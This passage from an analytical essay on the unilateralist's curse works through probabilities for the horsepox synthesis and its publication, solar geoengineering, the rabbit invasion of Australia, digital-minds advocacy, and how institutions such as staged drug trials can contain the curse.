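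The most worrying difference between auctions and unilateral initiatives is feedback. An overbidder bears the loss and soon learns of it. The harm from a unilateral initiative may take years to appear, fall mainly on other people, and be hard to trace to the decision. If the harm is severe enough, there may be no second attempt. People deciding on such initiatives are in roughly the same position as Kagel's inexperienced bidders, and even his experienced bidders had to learn again when the group grew.

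### Direct experiments on the curse

Lewis and colleagues tested the unilateralist's curse directly in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with about 1,500 people. Some experiments were economic games with members of the public, and others asked elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges what they would do in imagined situations. Everyone had the same goal, so no one was rewarded for acting first.

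As the model of naive deciders assumes, participants often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes kept them from doing something that looked beneficial. The first tendency was usually stronger, so participants acted too often overall. The excess was smaller when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they feared being responsible.

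This evidence supports the basic claim about the curse better than any auction can, and some of it comes from people whose jobs involve decisions of this kind. However, these professionals were responding to written scenarios, and it is easier to be bold or cautious when a choice has no real consequences. As of 2026, no direct test of the same scope seems to have followed, so we don't yet know how well the results would hold with other scenarios and larger groups.

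In the model, a dislike of responsibility might be enough to offset the curse in a small group but not in a large one. If it raises everyone's threshold by 0.5, with V = −1 and s = 1, the chance that someone acts in a group of two falls from 29.2% to 12.9%, close to the 12.0% that the best threshold would give. In a group of twenty, the chance falls only from 96.8% to 74.9%, while the best threshold would give 4.4%. People would have to become much more reluctant as the group grew, but someone who knows that nineteen others could do the same thing may well feel less responsible for doing it.

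## The three conditions in real cases

Experimenters can count the deciders and control what each one knows. In real cases, people rarely write down beforehand how much good or harm they expect from an initiative, so anyone applying the model has to guess at their judgments from what they said, often after the event. The model also assumes that people act for the common good, but real deciders may also want money, credit or recreation, so their motives need checking too.

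### Horsepox and the journals

In 2016 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill and is probably extinct in nature, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which a global vaccination campaign had wiped out by 1980. The journal PLOS One published the results in January 2018.

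A month later, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In the argument quoted by Lentzos (2018) in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, he imagines a hundred scientists who each decide in good faith whether making the virus would benefit humankind, and any one of whom can go ahead alone.

The hundred scientists are an illustration, and the real number who could have done the work was probably smaller. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that it took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, also judged it technically challenging. If the work was two spreads below neutral, a hundred independent deciders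 would have had a 90% chance of producing someone willing to do it, and at three spreads the chance would have been 12.6%. If ten teams could have done it, which is a guess, the chances fall to 20.6% and 1.3%.

The deciders are easier to identify at the next stage, when the team looked for a journal. Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had already rejected the paper and predicted it would probably appear somewhere anyway. Lentzos also mentions two rejections. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), at least one journal that declined the paper noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns. None of these accounts names the journals, and the other rejection may have been unrelated to safety.

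Authors can try one journal after another and stop at the first acceptance, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, but with journals instead of firms. If each journal would reject a harmful paper 84.1% of the time, such a paper has a 40.4% chance of acceptance when sent to three journals and an 82.2% chance when sent to ten.

PLOS One had a committee of about seven people discuss the paper by email for a couple of weeks instead of leaving the choice to one editor. The committee's chair, the poxvirus expert Grant McFadden, told NPR that everyone who gave an opinion thought the scientific value outweighed the concerns. The committee consulted no outside security experts. McFadden knew Evans well and said that practically everyone in the field knows everyone else. If the members' judgments had a correlation of 0.5, which is another guess, averaging seven of them would reduce variance only as much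 as averaging 1.75 independent ones.

Several outsiders wrote to the journal asking it not to publish. One committee member, the microbiologist Ron Atlas, saw the letters only a few days before publication and didn't think they would have changed his mind. Bidders in auctions did better when they saw other people's doubts, but only because they gave those doubts some weight.

### How far opinions about horsepox differed

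Published opinions of the work varied widely. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* that the supposed benefits don't justify the potential harm. Koblentz (2018) finds in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific case for the vaccine is weak and the business case is even weaker. Noyce and Evans reply that the same techniques could lead to better vaccines and cancer treatments. DiEuliis and colleagues take a position between them because they think the work is difficult enough to limit its misuse by some kinds of attacker.

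Part of the disagreement was about how much the paper would help someone trying to make smallpox. McFadden thought the technical advance was fairly minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told NPR that the paper contained things that nobody had done before and that he wouldn't know how to do. More discussion might have reduced the disagreement, but it would also have drawn attention to the most useful parts of the paper, and Endy declined to give details for that reason.

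Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduces four essays, two from people involved with the paper and two from people who wanted journals to handle such work differently. The essays can't be used to measure how much experts' judgments vary, because an editor who wants a balanced debate will choose two from each side even if nine experts in ten agree.

The average judgment is also a guess. Most of the outside experts who spoke up were critical, but people with strong objections are more likely to write articles. The formula also uses the average judgment of people who could have made the virus, and hardly any of these experts could have. If only poxvirus researchers had the skills, their average is the one that matters, and it may have been close to neutral or even favourable. Evans told NPR that, depending on the day of the week, he could argue either side about whether horsepox would make a better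 vaccine.

Self-interest fits the facts at least as well as an honest mistake. A company that wins approval for such a vaccine can receive a voucher for faster review of another drug and can sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox that Evans could have used for research. He didn't pursue it, partly because forgotten restrictions on the sample might later have prevented Tonix from selling a vaccine. Evans says he gains nothing personally from sales, though he consults for Tonix.

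Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, said he hadn't known that the sample might be available and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. Evans thought they had discussed it and said the confusion was probably his fault. So one conversation between the two partners might have stopped the project, without a vote or any adjustment for the number of other deciders.

The curse explains the journals' decisions better than the laboratory's. As far as the published accounts show, the PLOS One committee had no money at stake, and its members disagreed with other editors about whether publication would do more good than harm. People still dispute whether the committee was wrong. If the true value of publication was positive, the two journals that rejected the paper made a mistake, which PLOS One corrected.

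### Solar geoengineering

For solar geoengineering, the number of deciders depends on how large an action must be to count. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and early the next year the Mexican government announced it would ban such experiments. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, and a great many people could do something similar.

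Cooling the planet is harder, because sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and have to be replaced. Other countries could use that time to object, bargain or retaliate. This is why Armstrong can think that most cities could afford a programme, but that a single city is very unlikely to start one over the world's objections. Perhaps a thousand cities could pay for it, but only a handful of governments could keep it going for years against serious opposition. If the average judgment is two standard deviations below neutral, somebody is practically certain to act among a thousand independent deciders. With twenty the chance is 36.9%, and with three it is 6.7%.

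The choice between these numbers is largely a guess about politics. Armstrong bases his view on negotiations over pollution, but he concedes that pollution is more a problem of coordination. Those negotiations may be a much poorer guide to what a country would do with aerosols, because releasing them changes the temperature for everyone, while refusing to cut emissions leaves the other countries with a weaker agreement.

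It is also hard to say how much governments' judgments of a full programme differ or where their average lies. The possible benefits and harms are both large, which is a reason to expect the judgments to vary widely relative to their average's distance from neutral, but doesn't establish how widely.

Governments may also disagree without any of them making a mistake. The economist Martin Weitzman called geoengineering a "free driver" problem because cooling the planet is so cheap that the country that wants the most of it can provide it for everyone, including countries that don't want it. Cutting emissions is instead a free-rider problem, because cuts are expensive and each country is tempted to leave them to others.

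Suppose twenty governments agree completely about what aerosols would do but want different amounts of cooling because some have hotter climates. If the amounts they want have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the government that wants the most cooling wants on average about 0.37 degrees more than the typical one. The highest of the twenty values decides the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse, but here that value reflects a preference rather than an error. Seeing the other nineteen forecasts gives this government, the free driver, no reason to stop, because it already agrees with them.

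Weitzman's remedy, a vote that requires a supermajority, works for both the free-driver problem and the problem of mistaken judgment if countries obey the result. Pooling information solves only the second. The imagined country in the 2016 paper "estimates that the benefits of lowering temperature would exceed the costs", and in the model these are benefits to everyone. A real government would probably put its own citizens first, so a real programme would be at least partly a free-driver case.

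### Rabbits in Australia

The harm is clearest in the case of Australia's rabbits. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm and remind him of home, and he looked forward to hunting them. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

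Genetic evidence supports the date and the culprit. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), Joel Alves and colleagues trace the invasion to Austin's animals, but they also describe numerous introductions in the seventy years before his. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, and their populations stayed local. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, which probably made them better at surviving in the bush.

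So there were many deciders, and a good number of them had already acted. There is no evidence in this history that other landowners had considered releasing rabbits and decided it was too dangerous. The record in 1859 showed decades of introductions that had done little damage, so the average judgment was probably close to neutral or even favourable, though that is a guess. The true value was enormously negative.

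That is a shared error, and the number of deciders may have had little to do with it. The landowners of 1859 might well have voted to introduce the rabbits. Bostrom and colleagues are right that Austin acted alone and that the result was bad, but the introduction would be a case of the curse only if most of the other landowners had judged it harmful.

The rabbit case also breaks two of the model's assumptions. The value of the initiative depended on who carried it out, because some people released tame rabbits and others wild ones. Further releases also mattered after the first, because each one could start an invasion. If every release had a 2% chance of doing so, fifty releases would have a 63.6% chance of starting at least one. The 2% is invented, but the same calculation applies to any initiative that people can repeat and that usually fails harmlessly, and each harmless failure makes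 the next attempt look safer than it is.

Self-interest probably explains less here than it does for horsepox. Austin wanted the hunting for himself, and other people bore most of the harm. But he was a grazier, so he probably would not have released the rabbits if he had foreseen what they would do to pasture, including his own.

### Campaigns for digital minds

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* is about a possible future mistake. It describes ten organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, which are AI systems that might have experiences or other mental states that matter morally. Each organisation must decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue now. There is a 65.1% chance that at least one gets this decision wrong, and the consequences would affect the whole movement.

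The essay's number of organisations and their 90% reliability are illustrative. The independence of their judgments is also an assumption, and the essay notes that people working on digital minds already coordinate to some extent. If the organisations' judgments had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one errs would be about 40%.

There are better reasons to think the average judgment might be close to neutral. Waiting would give the science time to develop and probably lead to better policies, but those policies might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Both considerations are serious, so careful people could easily disagree about which is stronger.

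When organisations each choose when to act, the most impatient one sets the date for everyone. Suppose ten organisations each estimate the best year to begin a public campaign, with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of two years. The earliest estimate will be about three years too early on average. According to the essay, an organisation that finds itself acting long before its peers should treat that as evidence that it is too early.

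The essay names three ways real groups would do worse than the simple model predicts. One is that people tend to be too fond of their own ideas. A bias of half a spread would raise an organisation's error rate from 10% to 21.7%. If only one of the ten organisations thought of the campaign, the group's chance of a mistake would rise from 65.1% to 69.7%. If all ten thought of it separately and each regarded it as its own, the chance would be 91.4%.

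An organisation that judges badly will probably also run its campaign badly, which makes its mistakes more harmful. If a careful organisation launches a harmful campaign 5% of the time and does one unit of damage each time, while a careless one launches a harmful campaign 30% of the time and does two units, the careless one errs six times as often but causes twelve times as much expected harm. Risk tolerance may have a similar effect. According to the essay, bolder organisations will probably act more often, and the boldest may also carry out their plans less well.

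The essay assumes that all the organisations share the same goals, which leaves out self-interest. Real campaign groups also compete for donors and attention, and a group that could gain both by acting first would have an extra reason to act. But the essay also notes that groups can bargain. If one wants a mass movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would spoil its own, they can agree to do neither.

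### When institutions contain the curse

Armstrong accepts the theory in the 2016 paper but thinks existing institutions often keep the problem under control. Societies have long had to deal with biased and overconfident people, and courts, markets and universities can produce good results even if not everyone in them reasons well.

One of Armstrong's examples is a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find dangers. He says this even though many competitors are doing similar searches, which makes the curse seem like a reason for caution. Suppose ten researchers each have a 15.9% chance of putting forward a harmful molecule, so the chance that at least one does is 82.2%. If the molecule must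 then pass three independent trials that each catch 90% of harmful drugs, the chance that it reaches patients is less than 0.1%.

Those trials work because a drug has to pass all of them, whereas the horsepox paper needed to pass only one journal. Bostrom and colleagues say that a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for dangerous information, and suggest that this may have helped to lift the curse. Screening did lead a PLOS One committee to examine the horsepox paper, but as long as each journal decides separately, authors can keep submitting a paper until it passes one journal's screen.

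The horsepox team also went through official scrutiny. Noyce and Evans say they obtained all the institutional approvals they needed, commissioned a legal review and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. According to NPR, the university's lawyers checked that publication wouldn't break the law. But an action can be legal and safely conducted and still leave the world worse off, and it isn't clear that anyone had the job of judging whether making the virus would do so before the team made it.

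Lentzos finds similar gaps in American policy. The review rules didn't list horsepox, covered only research funded by the US government, and didn't require a collective decision. According to Defense One, the United States would probably have approved the experiment, but some European countries might have barred it. Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated this weakness. If scientists simply follow national law, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it, so the curse reappears among nations.

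A profession can sometimes restrain its own members. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. The pause was probably easier to maintain because it was short and relatively few people could do the work at the time, although Bostrom and colleagues don't discuss why it held.

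Armstrong says institutions are likely to fail in three areas: rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Horsepox fits all three, and in his view future artificial intelligence would too. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control. He worries more about new products from large technology companies than from small ones, because a large company can reach so many people at once that a harmful product may become too popular to ban.

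Rabbits fit Armstrong's list of warning signs less well, because they were neither new nor complicated and people had long experience of them. But that experience came from tame rabbits. A decider who looks for these signs could miss a familiar action that has become dangerous because one detail has changed.

### Whether scarce data widens disagreement

Armstrong's claim that scarce data on rare disasters widens disagreement seems right when people trust their models. But cautious people may stay close to what they expected before they saw any evidence, and scarce data then makes their judgments more alike.

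Take an initiative worth −1 and five deciders who each combine their own evidence with a shared starting expectation. The expectation has an uncertainty of one unit, and the errors in their evidence are independent. They act if the resulting estimate is positive:

| Starting expectation | Error in the evidence | Average judgment | Spread of judgments | At least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
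| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 57.8% |
| 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 84.2% |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 10.9% |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 3.1% |

In the top two rows, worse evidence makes the curse stronger even though the deciders disagree slightly less. This is because the distance between their average judgment and neutral shrinks by a larger factor than their disagreement does.

In the bottom two rows, worse evidence makes action less likely, because people who expect harm need strong evidence to change their minds. Lentzos wants something like this for dangerous biology. She would make scientists, funders and publishers prove that an experiment is safe, instead of making those at risk prove that it is dangerous. The drawback is that good experiments also have to overcome the presumption of harm. With errors of 2 and a starting expectation of −1, there is only a 29% chance that at least one of five people would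 approve an experiment worth +1, compared with 99.7% if they initially expected zero.

So Armstrong's conclusion holds for people who begin with an open mind about a new technology and for people who trust their own models too much, but not for people who begin suspicious enough of the technology. We usually don't know which of these groups the people able to act belong to.

### Conditions that change together

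The three conditions rarely change one at a time. Noyce and Evans report that the price of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years. Lower prices let more people into a field, and the newcomers may have less experience than the specialists already there. Since they chose to enter, they may also be more hopeful about what the technology can do.

The next table shows how much this could matter for an initiative worth −2. Careful teams judge it with a spread of 0.5 and less careful ones with a spread of 1:

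| Who can act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| Five careful teams | 0.016% |
| Twenty careful teams | 0.06% |
| Five careful and fifteen less careful teams | 29.2% |
| The same twenty, with newcomers biased by +0.5 | 64.6% |

The risk stays negligible even if the number of careful teams quadruples. Nearly all the danger comes from less careful people joining, so multiplying the old risk by the number of new laboratories would give a forecast that is far too low. In horsepox research, the need for rare skills may have kept many of these people out, but it will do so only while the work stays difficult.

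The same thing could happen to the digital minds organisations. If ten equally reliable organisations joined the original ten, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from 65.1% to 87.8%. If the newcomers were only 80% reliable, it would rise to 96.3%. The essay also predicts that coordination will become harder as the field grows, which would make the organisations' errors more independent.

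The risk can fall even as the number of deciders grows, because as a technology matures, people collect data, discover which fears were exaggerated and agree on methods. If the number of deciders rose from five to fifty while the spread of their judgments fell by a third, the chance that someone would launch an initiative worth −2 would fall from 10.9% to 6.5%. But this works only if people can learn from small mistakes, and with an escaped virus they might learn too late.

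Secrets can also gain deciders without anyone noticing. Bostrom and colleagues report that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate. The deciders therefore included everyone who could work out the mechanism, as well as the four governments, and some of those people had a much lower opinion of secrecy than the governments did.

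A single event can change everyone's judgment at once. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an extraordinarily powerful explosion. He decided to tell no one, and he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were making similar discoveries. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The war gave all the physicists able to speak a reason to reconsider their silence, even though their number hadn't changed much.

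One decider's action can have a similar effect on the next. Evans told NPR that somebody had to "bite the bullet" and that his colleagues could now go ahead with their own experiments. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to take note. Perhaps experts thought a second synthesis added little danger, or had become used to the idea. Either way, the next team to consider such a project would have had less reason to expect an outcry.
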